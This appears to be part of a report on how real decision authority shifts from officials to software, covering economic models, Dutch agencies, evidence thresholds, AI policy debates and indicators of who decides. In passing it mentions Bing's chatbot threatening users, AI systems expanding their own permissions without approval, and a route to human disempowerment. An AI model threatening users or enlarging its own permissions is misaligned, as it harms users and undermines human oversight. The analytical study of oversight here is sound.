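The person who signs a decision may not be the one who made it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board. Those executives, in turn, often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

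Aghion and Tirole explain the gap by who knows what. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until someone investigates them. Some would turn out so badly that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The superior finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best and can ignore his advice. If only he is informed, he recommends his own favourite, and she approves it because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. His advice therefore prevails in a share of cases equal to

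(1 − E) · e

Now suppose the superior is an official and the subordinate is a computer system that recommends decisions. At first the official understands 60 percent of the cases well enough to judge them herself, and the system can assess half of them. Then her caseload grows and the agency buys a better system.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Official is informed (E) | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| System is informed (e) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
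| The official's own judgement settles the case | 60% | 5% |
| The system's recommendation settles the case | 20% | 90% |
| Neither is informed, and nothing happens | 20% | 5% |

The system's share of real authority has risen from 0.20 to 0.90, even though no rule has changed. The official still signs every decision and may reverse any recommendation.

This can happen even if the caseload stays the same, because a better system also gives the official less reason to check it. In the model, the benefit of investigating a case herself is proportional to 1 − αe, where α (alpha) is the value to her of the system's favourite option as a share of the value of her own favourite. If α is 0.9, 1 − αe falls from 0.55 to about 0.15 as the system improves, so she would probably investigate less even if she had plenty of time.

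She may be right to do so. If always getting her own best option is worth 1, the expected value of the outcomes to her is E + (1 − E)eα. When she loses control, this value rises from 0.78 to 0.86 if α is 0.9, but falls from 0.70 to 0.50 if α is 0.5. She breaks even at an α of about 0.78, or somewhat less if she values the time she saves. Handing over real authority can therefore benefit the person who gives it up, if the system's aims are close enough to hers. This calculation leaves out the interests of citizens, who may see it differently.

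Urgency has a similar effect to overload. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior who has little time before a project loses its value will check it only superficially or not at all. They give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished.

Part of the model doesn't carry over to machines. Human subordinates put in less effort when their superior often overrules them, so Aghion and Tirole find that a superior benefits from taking on more than she can properly supervise. Software doesn't react this way, so that reason for leaving it alone doesn't apply. The model also makes formal authority look weaker than it has to be. Aghion and Tirole note that even an uninformed superior may be able to withhold approval until the subordinate proves he has ruled out the worst options. An agency could demand the same proof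 from its software supplier.

### From the street to the system

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe how real authority moved in two Dutch agencies. They begin with street-level bureaucrats, political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have a good deal of discretion, or freedom to choose within the rules.

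The officials who awarded student grants had plenty of discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print the officials' decisions. This clerical use also changed the steps before it, because printing decisions from templates required the department to sort them into standard categories. Those categories led to standard assessments, which determined what information officials needed to collect. By the early 1980s an official could only accept or reject the decision the computer proposed, and in practice pressed a button to accept it. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level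 bureaucracy. Officials still had discretion on paper, but detailed rules and software had already removed most of it. After a new law in 1986, clerks only typed in the forms and the computer decided, unless the student objected.

In a system-level bureaucracy, clerks no longer handle routine cases. In the student-grant system, for example, students enter their own details, and the software takes other data directly from the tax office and the municipalities. The system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts now have the discretion, because they choose how to turn the wording of a law into code. Those choices can amount to policy. The designers of the student-grant system wrote one interpretation of the travel-expense rules into the software, and an administrative court later rejected it. That single mistake affected every student to whom the rule applied.

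Dutch traffic fines went through a full transition more quickly, and it required only cameras, a database and a new law. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge made the final decision. Parliament then moved these offences from criminal to administrative law. Since then, cameras have recorded number plates and a central agency's computer has sent out the fines. Usually no official examines the facts unless the driver appeals.

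Bovens and Zouridis see gains as well as losses in the change. A computer, unlike an official, cannot look out of the window to see who came by car. They also cite Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that decisions complied with the law much better when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the system gave only partial support and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that the screen-level bureaucracy may be the worst of the three, which counts against the common assumption that keeping a person in the process makes a decision safer.

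System-level bureaucracies are rigid. Before 1990, a driver who could show that a traffic sign was missing might get a lower fine, but the new law did not allow this. Bovens and Zouridis propose hardship clauses for such cases and public access to the software's decision rules. They add that Dutch politicians approved the budgets and legal amendments for the transformation but never openly debated whether they wanted it.

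Two agencies are a small sample, and both were good candidates for automation because they handled huge numbers of similar cases under laws of the form "if this, then that". Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow.

### How small steps add up

The Dutch grants office changed gradually over thirty years, with no sharp break in any single year. Streeck and Thelen (2005) argue in *Beyond continuity* that modern political economies often develop this way, through small changes that add up to a transformation. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of the British House of Lords, which lost much of its power in 1911, gained appointed life members in 1958 and lost most of its hereditary members around 2000. The House survived these reforms, but changed from a stronghold of the aristocracy into a defender of civil liberties.

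Suppose officials judge 60 percent of cases themselves, and that share falls by a tenth of its value each year. The first year's drop, to 54 percent, could be mistaken for random variation. After twenty years, they would judge about 7 percent of cases themselves.

Mahoney and Thelen, building on Streeck and Thelen's work, distinguish four kinds of gradual change. Their examples don't involve automation, so the last column of the table adds some that do. The Dutch traffic law is real and the other three are invented.

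| Kind of change | What happens to the rules | Mahoney and Thelen's example | Example with automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Markets compete with state control in China and Cuba | A law replaces criminal proceedings for speeding with computer-issued fines |
| Layering | New rules join the old ones | Voluntary pensions grow up beside public ones in Europe | Caseworkers still decide, but must justify in writing any departure from a computer's score |
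| Drift | The rules stay the same while circumstances change | Japan's ruling party left electoral districts alone as voters moved to the cities | An official must still approve each case, but the caseload grows tenfold and nobody hires more officials |
| Conversion | The rules stay the same, but people use them in a new way | The YMCA turned from a religious mission into a community organisation | A statute provides that "the agency" shall decide, and managers start to count its software as part of the agency |

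Drift and conversion leave the rules unchanged, so anyone looking only for new laws and regulations would miss both kinds of transition. The worked case of the overloaded official is an example of drift.

Mahoney and Thelen argue that the kind of change depends on how easily opponents can block it and how much freedom the existing rules leave to the people who apply them. When opponents are weak, displacement is likely if the rules are tight, and conversion if they are loose. When opponents are strong, layering is likely if the rules are tight, and drift if they are loose. If the same pattern holds for automation, a public-sector union or a court that can stop an agency from formally replacing its officials may get drift instead, with the officials still in their posts but approving whatever the system recommends.

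Under the theory, small changes need not add up to a transition. For example, an agency may add a scoring system that its staff ignore. Whether a transition has occurred depends on who settled the cases at the start and who settled them at the end, however gradual or sudden the change was.

### Did the handover happen long ago?

Some writers think that people lost control of the important decisions to impersonal systems generations ago. In a 2010 blog post, "The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone", the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that the singularity had already happened. He identified it with the industrial revolution and the long nineteenth century, and considered it over by the end of 1918. In his view, technology had by then transformed human life in ways nobody could have forecast, and had brought about markets and bureaucracies, which he saw as vast, inhuman systems for processing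 information.

The political theorist David Runciman makes a related argument in his book *The Handover* (2023). He treats states and corporations as artificial agents, built to do things no individual can. They own property, take on debts and fight wars, and they can outlive all their members. He argues that people began handing control to such agents centuries ago, and that much now depends on how AI will combine with the power states and corporations already have.

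Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Shalizi and James Evans extended this line of thought to AI in *Science* in 2025. They argue that large AI models are best understood as cultural and social technologies, not as intelligent agents in the making. Such technologies let people use a much simplified form of what many others know. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know, an official category condenses a person's circumstances, and a language model condenses a large body of text.

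The historical point is sound, so "from people to machines" is too simple a description. An applicant whom a clerk rejected under a rule in 1950 was already dealing with an impersonal system. But people ran that system, and they could bend the rule, leak the file or resign. That freedom can matter a great deal, as it did in Mahoney and Thelen's account of American civil rights law. Congress created a deliberately weak commission against job discrimination in 1964. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, the courts read the law broadly, and the result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Software that applied the law as Congress intended would have kept it weak. But the same freedom let a Dutch official cut a girl's grant because she could sew, so losing it is not always bad.

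Ordinary software had already removed that freedom from Dutch speeding fines, so removing it would not by itself make AI new. One difference is that AI can be applied to more decisions. Conventional programs need rules that someone has spelled out, which is why Bovens and Zouridis expected "if this, then that" laws to be the easiest to automate. Such programs could do little with a requirement that an unemployed person be "actively seeking work", which an official has to interpret. A language model can read an applicant's letter and apply a vague standard to it, perhaps badly, without anyone first turning the standard into a checklist.

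AI also makes it harder to say who holds discretion. The designers of the grants system wrote down a rule on travel expenses, so a court could examine and reject it. A system that learns from examples may contain no such rule. Its designers choose the data, the goal and the limits, but they may not know in advance how it will treat a particular applicant. They therefore do not fully hold the discretion that the caseworker has lost.

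Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go much further and propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They say this is a claim about how the systems function and does not make them persons. They argue that earlier technologies such as the printing press strengthened existing actors, whereas AI systems now exercise power themselves by screening job applicants, deciding on loans and controlling what information people see.

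This is nearly the opposite of what Farrell and his co-authors say, and the examples do not settle which view is right. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues contrast AI with traditional software because it acts with "minimal human intermediation", but the Dutch fines computer did that in the 1990s. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans has chosen the model, profits from it and can replace it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues have a stronger case where no one in the institution understands the system well enough to correct it, or where replacing it would stop the work. In either situation, the model's real authority would be hard to take back. The definition of an institutional transition covers "who or what" settles a decision, so it applies whether AI is an actor or a technology.

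### The legal singularity

In 2016 Benjamin Alarie, a law professor in Toronto, wrote of a coming "legal singularity", an idea he and Abdi Aidid developed in a 2023 book of that name. They imagine a functionally complete legal order, in which practically any legal question has an immediate and just answer. The idea does not require runaway growth or superintelligence. In one respect it reverses Vinge's meaning, because the law would become almost perfectly predictable, while Vinge used "singularity" for the point at which prediction fails.

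Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, a working paper from Cambridge's Centre for Business Research, sets out Aidid and Alarie's case before arguing against it. Aidid and Alarie start from the harm legal uncertainty does. Advice is expensive, courts are slow, and rich parties can exploit doubts about what the law requires. They argue that machine learning could reduce those doubts by predicting how a court would rule. Their main evidence is that their models predict outcomes with more than 90 percent accuracy under an American tax doctrine on transactions that lack economic substance.

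They also answer the objection that computers miss something essential in legal reasoning, saying that their systems use the same established rules and facts that lawyers use. Critics also worry that the rule of law would suffer, but they reply that ordinary people already cannot find out what the law requires, so the predictability those critics want to protect does not exist.

Markou accepts much of the diagnosis but rejects a complete legal order as the solution. He argues that discretion would remain but move to the people who choose the training data, decide which facts count, set the thresholds and handle the exceptions. Bovens and Zouridis found this shift in the Netherlands, which provides some evidence for his argument. Citizens also have less say over a software contract than over a statute, and Markou suspects that access to these choices would be even more unequal than access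 to lawyers is now.

His second argument is that courts sometimes change the law when they apply old decisions to situations nobody foresaw. A model that predicts rulings from past rulings copies the backward-looking part of that process. Markou quotes the computer scientist Reuben Binns's point that a new court decision can overturn an old one, whereas a new data point is only added to the rest. This is a fair description of a statistical predictor like the tax model, but it is less true of a language model, which can read yesterday's ruling and apply it today. Somebody still has to make that ruling, though, and if the courts stopped deciding hard cases because software could predict the result, nobody would change the law in this way.

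Markou also makes the broader claim that the result would no longer be law. He relies on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described law as a system of communications that continually produces further legal communications. On this view, law needs "structured friction", such as time for appeals, a duty to give reasons and room for argument, and a system that decided everything instantly would replace law while keeping its vocabulary. Readers who do not share Luhmann's theory have little reason to accept that conclusion. But they can still accept that appeals and stated reasons let people find and correct mistakes, and they can ask whether a particular system preserves those safeguards.

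If a model predicts 90 percent of rulings correctly, the 10 percent it gets wrong may be the novel cases, where a judge's decision matters most. Even a perfect forecast would not amount to an institutional transition while judges still decide the cases. A transition would occur if parties treated the forecast as final and stopped going to court, or if judges adopted it without forming their own view.

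### Does AI damage institutions?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that the way these systems are built to work erodes expertise, short-circuits decision-making and isolates people from one another. Institutions such as the courts, universities and the free press depend on people who cooperate, take intellectual risks, challenge the status quo and can be held to account.

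The mechanism they propose for expertise is plausible, and something similar happened in the Dutch agencies. Handling a traffic offence once required legal judgement at several stages, but the collection agency's staff mainly checked addresses and dealt with payments that the computer could not process. Officials who stop judging cases may gradually lose the ability to do so. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E would then stay low even if the agency later gave them more time, and the transition would become harder to reverse.

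The word "destroy" is much harder to defend. Hartzog and Silbey themselves say that the great strength of institutions is their ability to evolve and adapt, which is a reason to expect at least some of them to adapt to AI. Their claim also covers AI systems in general, although a program that finds relevant precedents for an overworked public defender would affect a court very differently from one that replaces the judge. They also compare AI with institutions at their best, but many people cannot afford to use the courts, and Groothuis and Svensson's finding suggests that automation can make some official decisions more lawful.

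Whether an institution has been damaged is also a separate question from whether it has gone through a transition. A university could lose much of its expertise because students and staff let AI do their thinking, even while professors still decided every grade and appointment. The Dutch grants office handed its routine decisions to a computer, but it may well have treated applicants more equally afterwards.

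## Why might a claim of institutional change need less evidence?

Someone could have investigated who really decided on Dutch student grants in 1985 by visiting the office, reading its files and interviewing its officials. Nobody can do that for an event that might transform the world in 2030. For this reason, it is partly true that claims about institutions need less evidence than claims about a singularity. But "needing less evidence" has two meanings, and anyone who confuses them may believe a claim on poor grounds.

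### The argument

The argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. A singularity claim usually concerns the future. An institutional claim concerns decisions that an organisation has already made.
2. A singularity claim relies on a mechanism that nobody has observed in full, such as runaway self-improvement. An institutional claim relies on delegation, which people have observed many times.
3. A singularity claim covers the whole world, or at least a whole economy. An institutional claim covers one class of decisions in a known organisation.
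4. The organisation keeps records of its decisions, and outsiders can sometimes inspect them.
5. A claim needs less evidence if it was more likely to begin with and if the evidence bears on it directly.
6. Therefore an institutional claim usually needs less evidence than a singularity claim.

Several writers have defended parts of this argument. Thorstad asks for unusually good evidence of an intelligence explosion because the claim is so ambitious. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the claim that AI could cause severe disruption needs less evidence than the claim that it could cause extinction, because it is a weaker claim. They add that a long causal chain needs separate support for every step. If a prediction depends on five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones do, the chance of all five is about 33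 percent. Proving the first step raises it only to 41 percent.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also narrow their claim by describing AI's power over decisions without settling whether AI is conscious or has moral status. One could likewise study a benefits office without settling whether superintelligence is coming. In *The singularity and our institutions* (Oman Observer, 2026), the management consultant Ziad Alzaidi thinks governments should worry more about whether their institutions could cope with the singularity than about whether it has arrived.

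The premises need some qualification. The first doesn't fit Altman's "gentle" singularity, which concerns the present. An institutional transition also has to last, so anyone who says one happened this year is making a small forecast.

The fifth premise depends on experience more than logic. Extinction can't be more likely than severe disruption, because it would involve severe disruption. But a singularity need not change any particular office, so logic alone doesn't make institutional change more probable than a singularity. Institutional change deserves a higher starting probability because agencies have already handed decisions to computers, as the Dutch did with grants and traffic fines, while nobody has ever seen an intelligence explosion.

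### Less evidence for the same confidence

Probability theory makes the conclusion exact. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. New evidence changes them as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator starts with a probability of 0.20 that software now settles most refusals in a benefits office. She then finds a pattern in the files that would appear in 60 of every 100 offices where software does this, and in 6 of every 100 where it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 10, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.5 and the probability to about 0.71.

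A colleague who studies the singularity starts by giving his claim a probability of 0.02. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises that to only 0.17. To reach 0.71, he needs a ratio of about 120, slightly more than the 100 he would get from two independent findings that strong.

He may also have trouble finding evidence that strong. Rapid progress in AI, for example, is weak evidence of a runaway. If each report of it has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, he needs about twelve independent reports, and they are unlikely to be independent when most of them concern the same few companies.

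Both investigators are aiming for a probability of 0.71, and the institutional claim needs less evidence because it starts closer to that figure. But this depends on the starting probabilities, and people disagree about them. If she had started at 0.05, her evidence would have taken her only to 0.34. Someone who already gives the singularity a probability of 0.20 needs no more evidence for it than she did for her office. She could, however, check how often similar offices have gone through a transition, while he has no comparable record for the singularity.

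### Less confidence before acting

People often take precautions against events that they don't expect. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain the rule that users of weather forecasts can follow. Suppose bad weather has probability p and would cause a loss L, which a precaution costing C would prevent. Doing nothing costs pL on average, so the precaution is worthwhile if

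p > C / L

If a precaution costs a tenth as much as the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking once the probability of that loss exceeds 0.1. A governor may therefore be right to evacuate a city that a hurricane will probably miss.

The next table, also with invented numbers, applies the rule to an audit of one agency and to a halt in AI development.

| | Audit of one agency | Halt that averts a large loss | Halt that averts a catastrophe |
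|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | €200,000 | €300 billion | €300 billion |
| Loss averted | €4 million | €600 billion | €30 trillion |
| Act if p exceeds | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The investigator could justify the audit at her starting probability of 0.20, before she opened any files. The halt in the middle column requires ten times as much confidence as the audit. In this second sense, a lower threshold means that people need less confidence to act when the burden of acting is small compared with the loss.

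But the last column shows that the rule does not always favour the institutional claim. If a halt would avert a loss a hundred times as large as the loss it causes, it is worthwhile at a probability of 0.01, lower than the figure for the audit. Someone can therefore call for a halt without believing that disaster is likely. The dispute is then about the size of the loss and whether a halt would prevent it.

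Palmer and Richardson note that the rule requires a number for the loss, even when the loss includes human suffering. Any number for the loss of human control over the future is largely a guess, and the threshold depends on that guess. The threshold also depends on whether the action works. If only one audit in four led the agency to correct anything, an audit would avert a loss of €1 million on average, and its threshold would rise to 0.20. A halt that one country observed and another ignored might avert very little.

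The rule also leaves out that people can often wait for better evidence. Waiting makes sense if the harm grows slowly and remains reversible. An audit has the advantage of producing some of the evidence people would be waiting for.

### How bad would a mistake be?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that accepting a claim is connected to acting on it, though this report has so far treated them separately. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner wanted far more confidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would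 not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked how sure they needed to be.

One reply is that scientists can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner answered that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. His answer is clever but not very convincing, since a scientist can offer a figure as a best estimate without treating it as settled. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that Rudner's argument deserved criticism but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

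The philosopher Heather Douglas gives a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She uses Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Hempel considered the risk scientists take when they reach their conclusions. Douglas points out that they also take it when they choose a method, record data and interpret them. By the time they report a probability, they have already made choices that could be wrong.

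One of her examples, which she also uses in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, is a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Over the next fourteen years, three groups of scientists re-examined the same slides of liver tissue and disagreed about how many rats had cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer could lead to needlessly strict regulation, and counting them as healthy could leave people exposed to dioxin. A policymaker who sees only the final cancer rate cannot tell how the scientists classified the doubtful slides.

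The investigator in the benefits office would have doubtful cases too. Suppose that, out of 1,000 refusals, software clearly settled 450 and officials clearly settled 350. In the other 200, an official looked at the file briefly and agreed with the software. The software's share is 45 percent if she counts those 200 as settled by officials and 65 percent if she counts them as settled by software, so whether she finds that it settles "most" refusals depends on a choice her readers might never see. She could avoid the problem by publishing both figures.

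Whether a false alarm or a miss is worse depends on the setting. Douglas contrasts emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. A claim that judges had let software decide their cases could cast doubt on thousands of rulings, so an investigator should want more evidence for it than for the same claim about parking permits. Inductive risk can therefore increase the evidence an institutional claim needs as well as reduce it.

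Douglas also argues that values can help determine how much evidence to demand but are not evidence themselves. A reporter's desire to expose an agency doesn't make an accusation against it any more likely to be true.

Neither meaning of a lower threshold justifies a weaker standard of proof. The two investigators wanted the same confidence in their conclusions, although one needed more evidence to reach it. An agency can sensibly order an audit when the probability of a transition is 0.06, but it would be wrong to announce one, because there is still a 94 percent chance that none has taken place.

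### Objections

Some claims are easy to support because they are vague. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues write that AI systems can increasingly "structure preferences, constrain choices, and distribute resources", but supermarkets can do these things too. If almost any observation fits a claim, the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 and the evidence hardly changes the claim's probability. A testable claim needs to specify the decisions, the period and what would count against it. For example, "AI influences benefits decisions" is too vague to test, but an office's files could disprove the claim that "since 2024, software has settled most housing-benefit refusals in this office". The objection that a claim is too vague applies to many claims about AI and power, but not to those specific enough to test.

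Many computerised offices do not satisfy even a specific claim of institutional change, because their computers do only clerical work. But the Dutch grants office satisfied it decades ago, and other offices that apply simple rules to large numbers of cases have probably done so since. This is a good reason to start with a fairly high probability for the claim, but it also means that one more such office is weak evidence about whether AI is changing government.

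Testing the general claim that decisions are passing from people to machines requires a sample of offices. If investigators picked 100 at random and found that this had happened in 30, the true share of offices would probably lie between 21 and 39 percent. If they instead picked offices where newspapers had reported scandals, they would learn almost nothing about that share. A claim of institutional change therefore loses much of its advantage in needing less evidence as it covers more offices.

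A more serious worry is that people will establish the modest claim and then talk as if they had established the strong one. Sienicki and Sienicki guard against this when they discuss permanent human disempowerment. They describe a route in which people hand important decisions to AI, gradually lose their influence and finally lose any realistic way of regaining it. Each step needs its own argument, and showing that people delegate decisions establishes only the first. People who delegate may still have the right to decide, the ability to replace the system and institutions that can change the arrangement.

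Software might well decide refusals in a benefits office whether or not a singularity is coming, so finding that it does is weak evidence for a singularity. If the finding were 1.2 times as likely with a singularity on the way as without one, the formula for odds would raise the probability of a singularity from 0.02 to only about 0.024.

Alzaidi's article shows how easily evidence for one claim can be mistaken for evidence of another. He argues that AI is already weakening the assumptions behind modern institutions, such as the scarcity of expertise, and cites a finding that 78 percent of organisations used AI for at least one function in 2024. But that figure doesn't measure how many organisations let AI settle decisions. A critic could just as easily make the opposite mistake, by treating evidence that no singularity has begun as evidence that officials still make the decisions.

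The argument is weakest for claims about causes. Records may show that officials settled most cases in 2020 and software settled most in 2026, but judging whether the software made decisions harsher requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Suppose an office's refusal rate rose from 20 to 30 percent after it introduced the software. If the rate at similar offices without the software rose from 20 to 27 percent over the same period, perhaps because parliament tightened the law, the software probably accounts for about 3 of the 10 percentage points. That estimate assumes that, without the software, the first office's rate would have risen as much as the others' did.

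Institutional claims are still somewhat easier to support, because there are many offices to compare and they often adopt a system at different times. METR had no such comparison for Anthropic, and nobody can compare the world with one without AI. But a causal claim about an office still needs considerably more evidence than a description of who decided what.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

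Governments face a similar problem when they decide whether to regulate AI developers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and a large international team called it an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Measures based on thin evidence may prove unnecessary or useless, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in AI's abilities could even make it too late to act. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. It makes no policy recommendations. According to the report, AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its present pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030, so policymakers cannot resolve the dilemma by relying on a single forecast.

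*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, offers a partial solution. It covers some risks now and defers others until there is more evidence about the AI abilities that would create them. According to the plan, although precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, waiting for conclusive evidence is not an option when the harm could be severe.

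*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is more critical of calls to wait. It describes a varied group of politicians, researchers and investors who want strong evidence before governments regulate AI. For example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and argued that rules should rest on empirical evidence. That year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers wrote that the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers want "highly committal policy".

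Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for instance, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and a technology can look safe until its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. The companies that regulation would affect also produce or fund much of the research on AI.

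Calls for more evidence have been compared to the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for years. The comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is always wrong. Tobacco companies were casting doubt on harms that researchers had already documented, whereas many of the worst harms people fear from AI are still predictions.

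Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen goals for regulation, including registers of the most advanced AI systems, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

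This applies the second meaning of a lower threshold to regulation, with process rules resembling the audit and some substantive rules resembling the halt. Casper and colleagues also address the complaint that their fifteen goals would burden developers. They reply that process rules generally cost far less than substantive ones, and that leading companies have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. Others might fear a slippery slope towards stricter regulation. They reply that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

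The reply about cost is convincing for only some of the goals. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule practically negligible, since the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. An independent assessment is a much larger undertaking. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, and other developers might have to open their records to outsiders for as long. Such assessments may well be worthwhile, but justifying them takes a higher probability of harm than justifying a register.

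Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen researchers did not disclose their ties to companies in the 2024 article. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Bommasani and his co-authors wanted strong evidence for highly committal policy, and Casper and colleagues accept that substantive rules may have to wait.

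They were closer still by July 2025, when the same seventeen researchers and three colleagues argued in *Science* that governments should use policy to produce evidence. The researchers, who this time listed their company ties, proposed incentives to test models before release, mandatory disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harms after release and legal protection for independent researchers. They also acknowledged that the tobacco industry had exploited inconclusive studies.

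The *Science* group and Casper and colleagues still disagree about marginal risk, the extra danger AI poses beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. The *Science* group wants to focus on it, but Casper and colleagues object that estimates of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which goes further than the proposals in *Science*.

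The dispute also bears on the fourth premise, that organisations keep records which outsiders can sometimes inspect. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could help an opponent in court. A public agency that fears lawsuits has a similar reason not to record how its officials respond to a computer's recommendations. A law that required the agency to keep both the recommendation and the final decision would be a process rule in Casper and colleagues' sense, and complying would cost fairly little if the agency already stored its decisions electronically. Without such records, an investigator might have to rely on interviews to work out who made a decision, and a claim about the agency could become nearly as hard to check as a claim about the inside of an AI laboratory.

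## How can one tell who or what really decides?

If an agency stores both its software's recommendations and its officials' final decisions, an investigator can count how often the two differ, but she can't tell from the count who decided the cases. An official who approved 98 of 100 recommendations may have examined every file and agreed, or may have opened none of them. Either way, the official had the formal authority to decide. To find out who had real authority, the investigator needs several indicators, preferably ones prone to different errors.

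### Six indicators

| Indicator | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases closed without a human | Count the decisions that took effect before anyone opened the file | One click can "review" hundreds of cases |
| Override rate | Divide the rejected recommendations by all recommendations | A low rate fits both an excellent system and inattentive officials |
| Time per case | Log how long officials spend on each file, and compare this with the time they need without a recommendation | An open file may go unread, and experts can be quick |
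| Control of the objective | List who may change the rules, data and thresholds, and who last did so | The person with permission may simply follow the supplier's advice |
| Contestability | Follow a sample of complaints to see how many changed a decision, and how soon | People who don't know why they lost may never complain |
| Ability to work without the system | Switch it off for a trial period and record the backlog and the errors | Staff may cope for a day by working overtime, but not for months |

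The share of cases closed without a human depends on what counts as human involvement. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) distinguishes systems whose output people can override from systems that cannot act until a person has made a judgement. An agency with the first kind of system could truthfully claim that its staff supervise every case, even if nobody has looked at most of them.

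*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures for AI companies that automate their own research, and several would also work in a benefits office. One is a list of the actions an AI system may take with each level of human approval, including none. The list takes little effort to keep, but it records only formal authority, because officials might approve whatever reaches them.

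Chan and colleagues also suggest software that tracks how much of the day researchers spend reviewing AI output. They acknowledge that it cannot measure mental effort. Still, time records can set an upper limit on how much checking took place. An official who closes 400 cases in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each. If a proper check takes at least six minutes, she can have properly checked at most 80 of them, or 20 percent.

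Who controls the objective matters even when people decide every case on its merits. Suppose a tax office investigates everyone whose fraud score is above 70. Inspectors may judge each case fairly, but whoever lowers the threshold to 60 decides that thousands more people will be investigated. Anyone trying to find out who really decides should therefore ask for the record of past threshold changes as well as the list of people allowed to make them.

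Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, would also check whether an AI system can expand its own permissions or capacity without outside approval. They would keep AI from making irreversible decisions and from directly controlling critical resources, such as weapons or bank accounts. An auditor could check much of this from access records.

Their overall measure of control multiplies the number of decisions by their average impact, how widely they spread and the share that take effect without substantive outside reversal. It is harder to use because impact has no natural unit. Suppose a computer makes 1,000 decisions a day with an impact of 1 each, while a judge makes two with an impact of 100 each. If the other factors are equal, the computer has five times as much control as the judge. If someone rates each of the judge's decisions at 1,000 instead, she has twice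 as much control as the computer. The share of decisions that take effect without reversal is more useful on its own, but an investigator still has to find out whether the people who could reverse a decision are really examining it.

### Why the override rate misleads

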